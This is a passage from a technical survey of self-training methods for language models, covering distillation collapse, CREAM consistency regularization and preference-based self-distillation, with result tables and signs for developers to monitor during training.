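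The update itself may encourage repetitive text. It weights each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Averaged over text sampled from the student, this difference is minus a KL divergence, so it is normally negative. In a passage that keeps repeating itself, both models can predict the next token almost perfectly, so the difference is close to zero, which is a high score when most others are negative. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

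Subtracting a reference policy, as Direct-OPD does, would cancel any credit for text that is equally predictable before and after the teacher's training, but it wouldn't guarantee that the remaining signal favors good answers.

The collapse was not visible in the loss, which fell as smoothly as in the successful run because the optimizer was working properly on a training signal that was wrong.

Even the successful run mostly redistributed probability among responses the student could already produce. The trained student was much more accurate with one attempt per problem, but the untrained one caught up when both had 256 attempts. A manual check found no problem that only the trained student could solve, though the check favored the untrained student, which received up to 1,024 attempts on the disputed problems. Still, the result resembles the ideal loop, where training makes some existing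 responses more likely without adding new ones.

Two changes prevented lasting collapse without replacing the teacher. The first was to leave responses that reached the length limit out of the loss. Average accuracy on the AIME problems and a fourth test, AMC 2023, rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of the sampled responses still contributed to training. The gain was 0.5 points with an 8B teacher and 2.6 points with a 30B teacher. The second change was to start from a student that had already been finetuned on example answers. This student reached a higher final accuracy, 16.4%, partly because it was stronger at the start.

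### Consistency regularization

CREAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, relies less on a model's rankings when they change between rounds. In each round, the current model and the previous one both rank five responses to every prompt by implicit reward, measured relative to the initial model. For each prompt, Kendall's tau ($\tau$) is the number of response pairs that both models put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total of ten pairs. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts. If the models agree on eight pairs for every prompt, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8.

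DPO then trains on the best and worst responses with the same softened loss as SPA, except that $C$ and $1-C$ replace the weights 0.9 and 0.1. The target for the implicit reward gap is $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, or 1.39 for $C = 0.8$. Because $C$ is an average over all prompts, every pair in a round has the same target. CREAM therefore lowers the confidence of all labels in a round equally, whereas SPA tries to pick out the doubtful ones.

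The table gives average accuracy on the five tests. Before the loop, it was 80.2% for Llama-3 and 49.4% for Llama-2.

| Labels | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 81.0 | 80.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| With an added penalty on policy change | 81.0 | 81.8 | 48.4 | 48.1 |
| With a fixed, manually chosen $C$ | 80.9 | 81.3 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
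| CREAM | 81.7 | 83.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Outside labels | 83.1 | 82.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

For Llama-2, a fixed amount of softening prevented the decline almost as well as the measured consistency rate. The measured rate helped Llama-3 more, adding two points in the second round. CREAM prevented Llama-2's decline but left it only about one point above its accuracy before the loop, and nine points below the result with outside labels.

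CREAM's rankings also became more stable. The consistency rate between its last two models was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the unregularized loop. The figures for the unregularized loop are doubtful, because an earlier comparison gives it an average Kendall correlation of −0.22 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the two averages cannot differ that much over complete rankings of five responses.

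Stable rankings can also be wrong. In the ideal loop, the order of the responses never changes, so $C$ would equal 1 and CREAM would not soften the labels, however many errors they contained. The method can detect noise that varies from round to round, but not an error that the current and previous models share. An outside reward model is a better check for a weak model. When Wang and colleagues compared Llama-2's rankings with those of their outside labeler instead of the previous model's, accuracy after one round was 50.2%, compared with 48.8%. The change made almost no difference for Llama-3.

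### Preference-based self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution. Training the student to match the teacher's token probabilities can improve the student at first and then make it worse. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao et al., 2026) reports that the accuracy of a model trained with on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) peaked early on AIME 2025 and then declined.

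PBSD starts from the usual KL-regularized objective with the teacher as the reference policy, so the best policy can be better than the teacher. In each update, the teacher and the student both answer the prompt, and PBSD applies the DPO loss with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The loss fits the implicit reward, and the labels depend only on which of the two wrote the answer. The teacher stays frozen at the initial checkpoint.

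The table compares the methods after 500 training steps. The mathematics scores are averages over three competitions, and the tool-use test has 94 examples.

| Model | Task | Before training | OPSD | GRPO | PBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 37.3 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 60.9 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 61.5 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
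| Qwen3-1.7B | Tool use | 36.9 | 37.2 | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Tool use | 45.7 | 53.9 | 58.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 61.3 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 72.0 |

PBSD scores highest in every row, but it beats OPSD by only 0.5 to 1.1 points in mathematics. The tool-use scores are based on 94 examples and have a sampling error of about 5 points, so PBSD's lead over GRPO there is uncertain. The training curve is more relevant to repeated training because it shows that PBSD kept improving on AIME 2025 after OPSD had begun to decline.

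The theory does not fully explain the improved stability. The objective assumes a reward that favors some of the teacher's answers over others, but the training data contain no such reward. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the preferred and rejected answers would come from the same distribution, and the average gradient would be zero. The loss therefore does not systematically push the student beyond the teacher. The stability could come from the frozen teacher, the pairwise loss or both. OPSD declined, so if its teacher was also frozen, a frozen teacher alone is unlikely to explain the stability. Yu and colleagues found no clear benefit from updating the teacher every five steps.

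Unlike DICE, PBSD doesn't train the model entirely on its own feedback, because the worked solutions contain information that the student doesn't have. PRIME also gets outside information, from checked answers.

### Signs to monitor

The training loss and the implicit reward can both improve while the responses get worse, so they are poor warning signs. Four other measurements are more informative, especially when developers take them on the same prompts after every round.

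Response length is the easiest warning sign to monitor. In the collapsed distillation run, the average response became seven times as long, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 4% to 99%. Length can also rise for good reasons, such as more careful reasoning, so it helps to count cut-off and repetitive responses separately. For chat models, a similar warning sign is an uncorrected win rate that rises faster than the length-corrected one.

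Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. In the three-response example with a fixed reference, it falls from 0.90 to 0.37 after three rounds and to 0.01 after five. It would fall just as much if A were the worst answer, so low entropy shows that the policy has become more certain but doesn't show whether it is wrong. Cui and colleagues measured a related quantity, the similarity between responses to the same problem. It increased in both their runs, but much more sharply in the one that collapsed. A sudden drop in variety is therefore a better reason to stop training than a gradual one.

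The log-probability of preferred responses can reveal likelihood displacement. Developers should measure it on held-out pairs with outside labels, because a bootstrapped model selects its own preferred responses again each round. Some decline is normal. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates improved as this log-probability first fell, then dropped as it fell further. No threshold applies to every model, so the trend is only useful alongside a measure of quality.

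Agreement with an outside judge provides that measure. The judge can be a person, a program that checks answers or a reward model trained on other data, as long as its errors are largely independent of the policy's. The judge should compare randomly chosen responses, not pairs selected by the implicit reward. It should also compare each new policy with the previous one, because labels can remain fairly accurate while the policy trained on them gets worse. If the implicit reward keeps rising while the judge's comparisons show no improvement, further rounds are probably amplifying errors.
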